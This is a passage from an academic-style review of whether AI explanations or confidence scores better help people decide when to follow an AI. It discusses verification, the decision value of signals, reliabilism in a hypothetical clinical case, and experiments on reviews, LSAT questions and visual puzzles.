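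A person who could always tell whether an AI's answer was right would benefit even from an AI that is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that chooses among 1,000 possible labels for an image and is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with perfect verification, by accepting the AI's correct answers and labelling the other images unaided. The gain is larger in the thousand yes-or-no cases, because knowing that one answer is wrong shows that the other is right. Someone who could verify every answer would get all 1,000 cases right, including the 50 that the person and the AI would both get wrong alone, which deferral cannot recover.

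To support the thesis, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies. Teams with explanations did not reach complementarity in 21 tasks, 17 of which used feature importance. Teams did reach it in five tasks, and Fok and Weld credit explanations that let people verify the AI's answers. Those five were mazes, trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people worked on with an interactive language model. Tasks in both groups used written rationales.

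The remaining three tasks fit the thesis less well: the review-sentiment and logic tasks of Bansal and colleagues and an image-labelling task of Taesiri and colleagues. Teams with explanations reached complementarity on all three, but so did teams that saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld conclude that the explanations may have added nothing. That keeps the results consistent with their claim about what makes explanations useful, but it also means that complementarity does not require verification. Fok and Weld knew the studies' results when they did the sorting, and they treat verifiability as a matter of degree, which makes the thesis hard to refute.

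A more recent measure, from *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), makes this easier to test. One set of raters judges whether an AI's answer is correct from the answer alone, and another set also sees the AI's written justification. The measure sorts answers into four groups by whether the AI was right and whether the first raters judged the answer correctly, then averages the second raters' accuracy across the groups. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the AI is.

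Language models did most of the rating. The most accurate AI systems tended to score among the lowest. Training one model on human preferences reduced the share of hard-to-spot arithmetic errors that raters caught, from 72% to 60%, perhaps because it made the wrong justifications more fluent. In a small check with 19 students, accuracy was 83.6% without justifications and 80.9% with them. Rewording the justifications to express calibrated confidence did not help. The methods that worked brought in outside information, by comparing a solution with other attempts at the same problem or adding a fact-check.

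### One scale for explanations and scores

Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo and their co-authors have developed a measure that applies to any signal, whether an explanation or a number. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value of a signal as the most it could improve the decisions of an ideal user. This user knows how often each signal goes with each outcome and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If u(a, s) is the payoff of action a when the truth is s, the value of a signal V is

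value(V) = R(V) − R(∅), where R(V) = E_v[max_a E(u(a, s) | V = v)].

R(V) is the ideal user's average payoff with the signal, and R(∅) is the best average payoff from taking the same action every time. The signal's value, R(V) − R(∅), is never negative because, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out, an ideal user can always ignore a signal. Real people may misread it and do worse than they would without it.

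Suppose the AI also gives a reason in each of the 250 disagreements from the thousand-case example, and the reason looks either sound or flawed to the person.

| | AI right | Person right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident, reason looks sound | 110 | 20 | 130 |
| AI unsure, reason looks sound | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| AI unsure, reason looks flawed | 20 | 70 | 90 |

Suppose a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Without a signal, the best policy is to follow the AI every time, which averages 0.85 per case. With the confidence score alone, the ideal user follows the AI only when it is confident and averages 0.89, so the confidence score is worth 0.04. With the explanation alone, the user follows the AI unless its reason looks flawed. The user then decides 130 + 70 = 200 disagreements correctly and averages 0.90, so the explanation is worth 0.05.

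With both signals, the payoff is still 0.90. The explanation therefore adds only 0.01 for someone who already has the score, and the score adds nothing for someone who already has the explanation. An experiment that compared explanations with no aid would show a gain of 0.05, but the score alone would have produced 0.04 of it.

A signal has value only if it can change a decision. In the first row of the table, the AI is right 85% of the time. If an explanation split these cases into two groups, one where the AI was right 75% of the time and one where it was right 95% of the time, it would be informative but worthless, because the user would follow the AI in both groups. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) makes this argument about human expertise and shows that the value of expertise depends on the payoffs. If wrongly following the AI were ten times as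 bad as wrongly overriding it, the user would override the AI in the 75% group but not in the 95% group, and the same explanation would be useful.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an ideal user who sees the whole case and the AI's answer gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. If that user also sees all the model's inputs, the AI's answer adds nothing either. The same reasoning applies to a confidence score. The signals in the table had value only because the user did not also have everything in the case file. Real people are in a similar position because they cannot extract all the information in an X-ray or a long document. Explanations and scores can both make up for this limit.

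So the first thing to measure is how much anyone could gain from using the information in a case better. Guo and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. The payoff is 1 if the biopsy finds disease, 0 if it finds none, and 0.5 if the doctor doesn't do one. Using hospital chest X-rays, they estimate that an ideal reader would gain about 0.12 per patient over the best fixed policy. They tried four kinds of explanation, two based on feature importance and two on similar cases, and none accounted for more than a small part of that gain on its own.

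They also reanalysed two earlier experiments. In the review-sentiment task, explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. In the fake hotel review task, heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 points, but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. The AI in that study was far more accurate than the participants, so anything that persuaded them to follow it would have helped, and most of the gain may have had nothing to do with which words the heatmaps highlighted.

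### Trusting the right cases

A person can follow the AI the right number of times and still lose accuracy by following it on the wrong cases. In the thousand-case example, the best policy based on the score follows the AI in 130 of the 250 disagreements. Someone who followed it in 130 disagreements picked at random would settle about 126 of the 250 correctly instead of 190, and the team would score 82.6% instead of 89%. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) call the loss from following the AI on the wrong cases discrimination loss. They separate it from reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. When they reanalysed the logic questions of Bansal and colleagues, they found that participants followed the AI slightly too often, but nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

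In the fake-review task, people who saw a statement of the AI's overall accuracy had less discrimination loss than those who saw heatmaps. An overall figure cannot distinguish one case from another, but it may have helped people decide how sure they needed to be before overriding the AI. Guo, Ustun and Hullman use this possibility to argue against Fok and Weld, since a warning that a model is unreliable does not verify any answer but can lead people to make better use of what they already know. The objection seems right but limited, because such a warning is closer to a confidence score than to an explanation.

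*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests that explanations could also draw attention to information that the AI uses and people do not. *ComplLLM* (2026) trains language models to find such information in text. Guo, Wu and colleagues built a version of SHAP on this idea and tested it with 421 people who estimated house prices. They disguised two of the six facts about each house so that people could not interpret them, but one of the two AI models could still use them. When people saw only that model's price estimate, their average error fell by 5.96 percentage points from that of their unaided estimates. Adding an ordinary SHAP explanation left the reduction about the same, at 5.88 points. Marking where the model had information that people lacked raised it to 6.94 points.

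The researchers based these marks on earlier participants' guesses and the true prices, so the explanation used information about outcomes, as a calibrated score does. They had also designed the task to create the advantage. With the other model, which did not use the disguised facts, the marked version reduced error by only 5.31 points. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) finds that the best highlighting rules for people who consider why the system chose to show them something are more complex and may confuse those who take the highlights at face value.

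### The requirements on an explanation

Together, these accounts place five requirements on an explanation. The first four follow from the arguments of Chen and colleagues and of Hullman's group. The fifth comes from Fok and Weld, but Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject it as a general requirement.

| An explanation must | Could a confidence score do this? |
|---|---|
| Help separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones when the person disagrees with it | Yes, if it discriminates well among those cases. |
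| Add something the person is not already using | Yes, especially if the AI has information the person lacks. |
| Change the decision in at least some cases | Yes, if the AI is wrong in more than half of its disagreements at some level of confidence. |
| Connect with something the person knows about the task | Only in part. The person needs an answer of their own and a sense of how reliable it is, but cannot use the score to judge the AI's reasons. |
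| Let the person check the answer with less effort than solving the problem | No. It can show which answers to check but not how to check them. |

The no-free-lunch theorem showed that calibration alone does not guarantee the first requirement. A convincing rationale does not guarantee it either. The fourth requirement favours explanations when the person knows something missing from the data behind the score. For instance, a doctor may know that a hospital has just replaced its scanner and recognise from an explanation that the model is relying on a mark left by the old one. A score calibrated on last year's scans would not reflect the change.

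For the fifth requirement, an explanation can do something that no score can. If a person and an AI both misread a contract, a low score might prompt the person to look again, but a quoted clause could show them the right answer. This advantage depends on the task, since nothing an AI could show a judge today would verify that a defendant will reoffend next year. On such tasks, an explanation has to improve on a score in one of the other four ways.

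## Philosophical arguments on whether a track record can replace reasons

Some philosophers doubt that a person needs any reason for an AI's output if the process that produced it is usually right. They point out that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. Their opponents reply that a doctor has to decide about one patient, and a good record on other patients may not apply to that one.

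### One patient, two recommendations

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a case that can be used to test both positions. A 75-year-old arrives at hospital with a small blood clot in the lung. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, which keep clots from growing but can cause bleeding. The doctor would rather withhold treatment and watch the patient closely, partly because the patient has described bad experiences with these drugs. Suppose one of those experiences was a serious bleed that nobody recorded, so the doctor knows about it but it is missing from the AI's input.

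Suppose also that the AI has recommended the full dose for 1,000 such patients, each time with 90% confidence, and that we later learn which of them were better off with treatment.

| Doctor's view | Patients | Better off with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful because of an unrecorded bleed | 50 | 15 |
| Doubtful for vaguer reasons | 150 | 125 |
| No doubts | 800 | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 |

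The AI's score is calibrated, and a doctor who always followed it would be right for 900 patients. A doctor who withheld treatment whenever they had doubts would be right for 820, and one who withheld it only after an unrecorded bleed would be right for 920. What would a doctor need to see to follow the third policy?

### Reliability without transparency

Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People are justified in believing that two and two make four because counting small numbers is reliable, even if they cannot say why it works. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applied this idea to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends it to algorithms in general. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if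 the algorithm is reliable, and they do not need to see how it works.

For Durán, a reliable algorithm is one that tends to be right across the range of cases it would meet, including new ones, which is not the same as having a good track record. Evidence of reliability comes from the algorithm's technical performance, its fit with the relevant science, and scrutiny by the communities that use it. Durán's cautionary example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Its AUROC was 0.95. When the researchers retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still rejects its outputs as grounds for believing that anyone is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network did not represent.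 But Durán concedes in a footnote that an explanation of the features the network used might have exposed the same flaw.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism for medicine. They argue that explanation methods only move the problem, because the heatmap or decision tree meant to explain a black box comes from a second program that is just as opaque. But if doctors may trust a diagnostic program because it has passed the right tests, they may also trust an explanation program if tests show that its explanations match the model's behaviour.

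For the patient with the clot, computational reliabilism supports a presumption in favour of treatment. It does not oblige the doctor to treat, because Durán and Jongsma hold that a justified belief is not enough to justify acting on it. However, they give no rule for when a fact like the earlier bleed should outweigh the AI's record. The closest they come is checking whether the model fits medical knowledge, since anyone doing this would ask whether it takes earlier bleeding into account.

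*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a related position from Alex John London (2019). London argued that medicine often has effective treatments before anyone understands why they work. He also argued that machine-learning models exploit associations and do not discover causes, so causal explanations of their outputs are often misleading. He concluded that doctors should judge a model as they would a drug, preferably by a randomised trial, and accept its opacity if it passes.

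Grote objects that a trial measures an average. A trial of the clot system might show that patients do better when doctors follow its advice, without showing that the advice is wrong for most of the 50 patients with an unrecorded bleed. The objection is weaker against a trial in which doctors may override the AI, because that trial would also measure how well doctors use what they know.

### Running the model instead of opening it

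Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, whereas the ability to run a model at will is both. Shen defines trust relative to a "contract", which specifies the tasks and the population on which the model must succeed. Evaluating trust means estimating how likely the model is to fulfil the contract.

Shen then ranks people's access to a model. At level 0, they do not know that it exists. At level 1, they know what kinds of inputs and outputs it has. At level 2, they can run it on any data they like, and at level 3, they can also see how it makes its decisions.

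Level 3 access is not necessary, because anyone with level 2 access can test the model on the contract's own tasks and population. Insight into a complex model is not sufficient either, because inspection alone rarely shows how the model will behave, which is why software engineers test code as well as reading it. Shen is more cautious in the text than in the title, saying that running the model is necessary "on many real problems" and allowing that insight alone can be enough for a simple model.

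In practice, level 2 access is enough only if the tester has cases with known outcomes from the population that matters. A hospital could run the clot system on thousands of old records, confirm the 90% figure, and still learn nothing about unrecorded bleeds. It would find that the system was right for only 15 in 50 patients with unrecorded bleeds only if someone thought to ask patients about earlier bleeds. It could then warn its doctors.

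Shen acknowledges that interpretability has an advantage, because people who see how a model works can spot a weakness with little or no data, before they have specified exactly what they want from it. One image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, so anyone who knew this could predict that it would fail on images of sauce without a spoon.

### When the doctor and the AI disagree

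Pozzi and colleagues discuss an argument by Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens about a dermatologist who reaches one diagnosis while an AI gives another with similar confidence. Without knowing how the AI arrived at its answer, the dermatologist can hardly judge how much weight to give it. A colleague who disagreed could point to a feature of the skin, and the dermatologist could look again. Grote and Berens suggest that "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice", because the AI probably learned from several experts. That is a reason to trust the AI in general, but it isn't based on anything about this particular patient.

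*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* suggests averaging the doctor's and the AI's probabilities for each possible answer. If the doctor gives treatment a 20% chance of being right and the AI gives it 90%, the average is 55%, which favours treatment. But among patients with an unrecorded bleed, treatment is right only 30% of the time. The method gives the AI's figure half the weight even though the doctor knows about the bleed and the figure therefore doesn't apply.

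A record of past disagreements would be more useful. The AI was right about 140 of the 200 patients the doctor had doubts about, so a score calibrated to the doctor's own view, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose, would be 70% for these patients. A doctor who saw that figure would stop withholding treatment over vague doubts and be right for 900 patients instead of 820. So a doctor can weigh a probability against their own doubts. But the 70% figure also covers the patients with an unrecorded bleed, and the doctor would wrongly treat most of them. The doctor could report stronger doubts about those patients to get a separate score for them, but would first have to judge how much the bleed matters.

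Pozzi and colleagues reject any blanket rule that doctors should defer to the AI, overrule it or call in a second doctor. They note that consulting a second doctor would take time this patient may not have, and that the second doctor might recommend yet another treatment. They also see value in the disagreement itself, because the AI's advice might lead the doctor to reconsider and choose a short course of anticoagulants, which neither the doctor nor the AI had proposed at first. A recommendation could prompt that even without an explanation.

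### A number, a list of inputs or a full reason

The doctor cannot tell from the AI's 90% alone whether it already reflects the bleed. If it does, nine in ten patients like this one are better off with treatment, but otherwise only three in ten are.

A list of the model's inputs, with their values for this patient, is mostly enough to resolve this question. If the earlier bleed is missing from the list, the doctor knows that the model didn't have that fact and can use medical knowledge to judge how far it should lower the 90%. A doctor who did this well would be right for 920 patients. The list doesn't show how the model weighs its inputs, so it belongs at level 1 of Shen's ladder, well short of interpretability. In Hemmer and colleagues' house-price study, teams who had a photograph that the model lacked likewise beat it without seeing its reasons.

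A list of inputs can still mislead, because a model may pick up an unlisted fact indirectly through another input. Suppose the bleed lowered the patient's blood count, and the low count reduced the AI's confidence from 90% to 60%. A doctor who saw that the bleed wasn't on the list and lowered the 60% further would count the bleed twice. An explanation that showed the effect of the blood count could prevent this.

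A full reason could also help a doctor who had not thought to compare the list with what the patient said. If the AI's stated reason was that the danger from the clot outweighs this patient's low risk of bleeding, the doctor would see at once that the claim about bleeding was false. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that such a reason need not give a complete or even a realistic account of the network. People can often judge whether a decision is justified if the reason is understandable in everyday terms of beliefs and aims and tracks the system's behaviour. Tracking is essential for this doctor, because a fluent rationale that mentioned earlier bleeding, when the score ignored it, would persuade the doctor to treat a patient who should not have the drug.

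### When the population changes

A good record at one hospital may also fail to transfer to another. Grote argues that this is a bigger problem for AI models than for drugs, because a model's accuracy can fall even at another hospital in the same city if the cameras, labelling or patients differ. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, as with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which succeeded in the United States but matched local doctors' best judgment in only a fraction of cases in South Korea and Denmark.

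If a second hospital had the same benefit rates but 300 of its 1,000 patients had an unrecorded bleed, the AI would still report 90% confidence for every patient. Treatment would be right for only about 742 of them. A doctor who overrode the AI for the patients with bleeds would be right for about 862. The doctor's knowledge would add 120 right decisions, compared with 20 at the first hospital.

Explanations can warn of such failures before the errors accumulate. Grote cites research on models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text markers, image edges or the position of the patient's shoulders, and anyone who knew this would doubt that the accuracy would hold elsewhere. But this knowledge matters most to the people who build and approve the model, who can look for such flaws before any doctor uses it. Grote also says that transparency is,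 strictly speaking, neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new settings, since developers could train it on more varied data or remove the misleading cues. In medicine, where data are scarce and misleading cues are common, Grote expects neither remedy to be enough by itself.

### Models built to be interpretable

Grote considers computational reliabilism promising but too vague. It sets no thresholds for accuracy or robustness, and Durán and Jongsma's formal definition requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be right than an unreliable one. A model only slightly better than a poor one would meet that standard. Grote is also wary of heatmaps, which "tell clinicians where to look but not what to see".

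Grote's preferred alternative is a model that is interpretable by design. The strong version uses simple models such as decision trees, while the moderate version adds interpretable components to a deep neural network. Grote's example of the moderate version is a system that Alina Jade Barnett and colleagues built for breast scans. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions in some training images. The system highlights the relevant regions of a new scan and compares them with typical examples it has learned. Its AUROC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91.

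Grote would rather have a model whose workings are reasonably well understood and whose performance is stable than one that excels in some conditions and fails badly in others. Grote presents this preference partly as a value judgment and says researchers have yet to show that such models reduce diagnostic errors.

For the clot patients, the choice depends on how much less accurate the interpretable model is and how many good overrides it leads to. Suppose it is right for 30 fewer patients in every 1,000 than the black box. At the first hospital, it would be right for 870 alone and 890 with the doctor's 20 good overrides, still fewer than the black box gets right alone. At the second hospital, it would be right for about 712 alone and 832 with the doctor's 120 good overrides. That is more than the black box's 742 but fewer than the 862 that the doctor could reach with the black box and a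 list of its inputs.

### The record of the team

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán apply computational reliabilism to the person and the AI together, working under a fixed procedure. Complementarity can be established only in hindsight, so it cannot guide a doctor's decision about a current patient. They argue that it should instead count as evidence that a human-AI process is reliable, which gives patients, managers and regulators a reason to accept its results. To collect this evidence, a hospital would have to record the doctor's first opinion, the AI's advice, the final decision and the outcome.

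In their account, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. No team can beat a perfect AI, but a doctor who always followed one would be part of a reliable process. Conversely, a team can outperform both the human and the AI working alone and still perform poorly. An unreliable AI can also contribute to a fairly reliable team. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a mathematics student using a free language model that makes plausible mistakes. The student checks the model's steps against textbooks and tests unusual cases.

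They also propose subtracting the burden of the interaction from the gain in accuracy, with each institution deciding how much weight to give that burden. If the doctor had to spend five minutes asking each of the 1,000 patients about earlier bleeds, the 20 extra right decisions at the first hospital would take about 83 hours, or roughly four hours each. At the second hospital, each extra right decision would take about 40 minutes.

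Ferrario and colleagues treat access to a model's internals as one contribution to reliability, often an optional one. They advise designers to give people structured ways to contest the AI's output, pass on difficult cases and handle disagreements, rather than rely mainly on explanations or confidence displays. On this view, an explanation, like any other part of the procedure, is worth including only if it improves the team's results. For the clot patients, a rule that doctors ask about earlier bleeds and check the answer against the AI's inputs might work as well as a full explanation. But such a rule covers only the facts somebody thought to include, so the case for explanations is stronger when the doctor knows something nobody foresaw.

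## Experiments that compare explanations with confidence scores directly

An experiment has to offer both explanations and confidence scores on the same task to show which people use better. Ideally, it would have five groups: people working alone, and people who see the AI's answer by itself, with a confidence score, with an explanation, or with both. The main experiments each leave out at least one of these groups, which limits what they can show.

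*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reported an early comparison, in which participants guessed people's income category with help from a machine-learning model. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2025) says that confidence scores improved trust in the model more than explanations did, and that explanations didn't help participants tell its confident predictions from its uncertain ones. The teams did not achieve complementarity, as they scored 73%, compared with 65% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's higher accuracy was part of the problem, because it left few errors for people to correct.

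### Adding explanations to a score

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In one task, participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was mostly positive or mostly negative. Another task used 50 book reviews instead, and the third used 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was RoBERTa, an early language model, which the researchers had trained further for each task. It scored 84% on both sets of reviews and 65% on the LSAT questions. People in pilot studies scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. Each group had about 100 participants, who learned after every question whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned a small sum for each right answer and a bonus if they scored above 90%, which they could not do just by following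 the AI.

One group worked without the AI, and another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, which the researchers had calibrated for the reviews. The remaining groups saw the answer, the score and an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. Some groups also saw the words that counted towards the opposite answer, either every time or only when the AI was unsure. One group saw highlights that a researcher picked by hand, to test whether better explanations would help more.

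No software could yet write reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so the researchers adapted explanations from a preparation book. The book explained only the correct answers, so one of the researchers wrote an argument for each incorrect answer. When the AI was wrong, participants therefore read a human-written argument for its answer.

On the beer reviews, people judged 82% correctly alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score. Those who also saw highlighted words judged 88% correctly, which was not significantly different. On all three tasks, every group with AI help did better than both the AI and unaided people, but no kind of explanation significantly improved on showing just the answer and confidence score. Hand-picked highlights did no better than automatic ones.

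The averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, and explanations affected the two differently. When the AI was right, explaining its answer made people more accurate. When it was wrong, explanations made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, but about 5% more accurate on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes about books were obvious to most people, who learned to be wary of it. Of the participants who judged book reviews, 30% said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the LSAT.

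The confidence score was a hard baseline for explanations to beat. On each set of reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 it was most confident about (96%) and on 18 of the other 25 (72%). These rates are close to the 95% and 70% of the two-level score in the thousand-case example. If a person accepted the AI's answers to the 25 high-confidence beer reviews and judged the other 25 alone, at the usual 82% accuracy, they would get about 44.5 of the 50 right, or 89%, which is what the teams scored.

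That does not show that people followed such a rule. Only 22% of those whose comments the researchers analysed mentioned using the score, and 6% said they had a cut-off above which they trusted the AI. The study also had no group that saw the AI's answer without a score, so the answer alone might have produced much of the gain. Because no group saw an explanation without a score, the experiment tests whether explanations add anything to a score, but not whether they could replace it.

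The comments also suggest that the explanations added so little because few people used them to check the AI's reasoning. Among people who said they used the explanations on the reviews, about three in ten used them to read faster and 17% to check the AI's reasoning. On the LSAT, where checking an argument takes more work, only 2% used them to check it. On the beer reviews, people who saw the hand-picked highlights were about as accurate as those who saw only the score, but 70% of them found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of the score-only group.

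### What people learn from explanations

Papantonis and Belle filled one of the gaps by including a group that saw only the AI's answer. They asked 112 people to predict whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, education and occupation. For each of 16 cases, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's help and answered again. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was 75% accurate and split them equally by whether people's confidence tended to be high or low and whether the AI's was high or low.

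The first of the four groups saw the AI's prediction, and each later group saw everything the previous one did and more. The second group also saw the AI's confidence, the third also saw how often the AI correctly identified high earners and low earners in general, and the fourth also saw SHAP charts of how much each fact had influenced the prediction.

All the groups except the one that saw only the prediction scored significantly above the AI's 75%. However, only the prediction-only group and the group that saw a prediction and a confidence score improved significantly on their own unaided answers, because the two groups that saw explanations happened to start with higher scores. The group with a confidence score but no explanation was thus the only one to score significantly above both the AI and its own members' first answers. This is weak evidence against explanations, since the groups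 that saw them had less room to improve. It is better evidence that a team can achieve complementarity without explanations.

In three of the four groups, including the one with only the prediction, people gained most when they were unsure and the AI was confident. This fits Li and Steyvers' switch-point rule, under which people should follow the AI when its confidence exceeds their own chance of being right. When both were confident, accuracy fell slightly after people saw the AI's help, and the fall was significant only in the group with explanations. One hint in favour of explanations was that when people in that group switched to a prediction of a high salary, they were right 80% of the time, even though they knew the AI was often unreliable about high earners. But such switches were rare, and the researchers offer the figure only as a lead for future work.

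The charts taught people how the model worked. In a final test, 18 of the 28 people who had seen explanations could identify the fact that most influenced the model's prediction for a particular person. Nobody in the other groups could. The group with explanations was also better at predicting the model's output and at working out what would change it, but no better at judging whether a given prediction was correct. This result fits the distinction Chen and colleagues drew between knowing the model's decision boundary and knowing where it departs from the true one. An organisation that must justify its decisions may value the first kind of knowledge even if accuracy doesn't improve, but complementarity requires the second.

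### Explaining why the AI is unsure

An explanation can include the reasons for doubting the AI's answer, which a confidence score compresses into one number. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 208 people who assessed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. The AI judged it false with 31% certainty.

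All participants saw the AI's verdict and certainty score and could open two documents the AI had relied on. One group saw nothing more. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict. A third instead read an explanation of the uncertainty, which listed passages that agreed or conflicted with the claim and described how each affected the AI's certainty. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

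| Group | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Score and explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Score and explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The small differences in use of the verdict were not statistically significant. The three groups used a correct verdict or declined a wrong one 69%, 68% and 70% of the time. People without explanations seem to have compensated by reading more of the documents, so the explanations may have saved effort, which these percentages don't measure.

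Warren and colleagues also picked the claims so that right and wrong verdicts each came with high certainty as often as with low. The score therefore could not help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, yet they used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. If explanations had done better, they would only have beaten an uninformative score. They did not do better, which shows that reasons for doubt don't automatically improve decisions, at least when people can read the evidence for themselves. The experiment cannot show whether any of the teams were complementary, because it had no group without the AI and nobody had to judge the claims true or false.

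Sun (2026) helped develop the method behind the explanations of uncertainty. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun considers an explanation's faithfulness, its plausibility, and its utility, which is whether it helps the reader achieve a goal. Participants in the experiment rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the score alone, at about 3.8 out of 5 compared with 3.3, but their decisions were no better, so the explanations were plausible without having more utility than the score.

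### Seeing an explanation or a number

Testing whether an explanation can replace a confidence score requires separate groups that see one or the other. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran two such experiments in *The Persuasion Paradox*, one with visual puzzles and one with LSAT questions. Each puzzle shows eight panels of shapes that follow a pattern, and the participant must choose the missing ninth panel from eight options.

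In a preliminary experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence in their own answers rose only after the explanation. The paper's title refers to this pattern of explanations persuading people without making them more accurate.

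The two main experiments had 20 people in each group. Everyone answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them.

| What people saw | Accuracy on puzzles | Accuracy on LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | Not tested |
| AI's answer | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Answer and heatmap | 55.0% | Not tested |
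| Answer and expert-written explanation | Not tested | 55.5% |
| AI alone | 60.0% | 60.0% |

On the puzzles, no aid clearly improved on showing people the AI's answer alone. The group shown probabilities gave 121 right answers out of 200, compared with 107 for the group that saw only the AI's answer, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size between such small groups. The AI alone would have given 120 right answers, so no group achieved meaningful complementarity.

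The groups differed more in how they handled the AI's mistakes. People who saw probabilities replaced 37.5% of its wrong answers with right ones, compared with 16.2% for people who read explanations. But those who read explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers (84.2% compared with 75.8%), so the two groups had similar accuracy.

Even the difference in error recovery may have little to do with explanations. The probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network that works from the puzzle images, and the written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Cohen and colleagues selected ten puzzles separately for each group so that every group's AI would be right six times in ten. The two groups therefore saw mistakes by different models, quite possibly on different puzzles, and DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to correct. In both experiments, the paper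 also reports the same test statistic for accuracy as for error recovery. Two different measures would hardly ever produce identical statistics, so one of the figures is probably an error.

A simple rule based on the AI's probabilities produced more accurate answers than the people who saw them. Cohen and colleagues took the answers of the 20 people in that group and replaced each with the AI's answer whenever the AI's top option led the next by more than ten percentage points. Accuracy rose to 69.5%, higher than that of either the AI or the group. The rule corrected slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes than people had (31.2% compared with 37.5%), but it kept 95% of the AI's right answers, while people had rejected about a quarter of them. The study used only ten puzzles, so a few lucky cases could account for much of the gain. The people had also seen the AI's advice before answering, so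 this is not ordinary deferral, in which the person answers alone.

### When written explanations won

The LSAT experiment produced the clearest success for explanations. People who read the AI's explanations scored 72.5%, significantly more than any other group. They accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. Both rates were the highest in the experiment, so the explanations did more than make people agree with the AI.

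This was probably complementarity, but Cohen and colleagues had no group that worked without the AI. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, so they would not have reached 72.5% on their own unless that answer had badly misled them. However, unaided people in the pilot study of Bansal and colleagues scored 67% on questions from the same test. The explanations might have helped a more able group much less.

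The confidence scores in this experiment were also poor. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5, which supplied the answers, to state its confidence in every option, and they did not calibrate the figures. The model tended to give its chosen option a very high probability whether or not the option was right. The scores therefore did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and people who saw them did no better than people who saw only the answer. The experiment shows that a good explanation can help more than a bad score, but it provides little evidence about how explanations would compare with a good score.

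The researchers attribute the difference between the two experiments to the form of the tasks. LSAT questions are verbal, so a reader can compare a written explanation directly with the argument in the question. In a visual puzzle, the reader must first turn the description back into shapes and keep them in mind, which takes attention. This plausibly explains why the written explanations were weak on the puzzles, but it cannot explain why written arguments failed to help on the LSAT in the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, or why the expert explanations, which Cohen and colleagues took from that study, helped so much less than the AI's.

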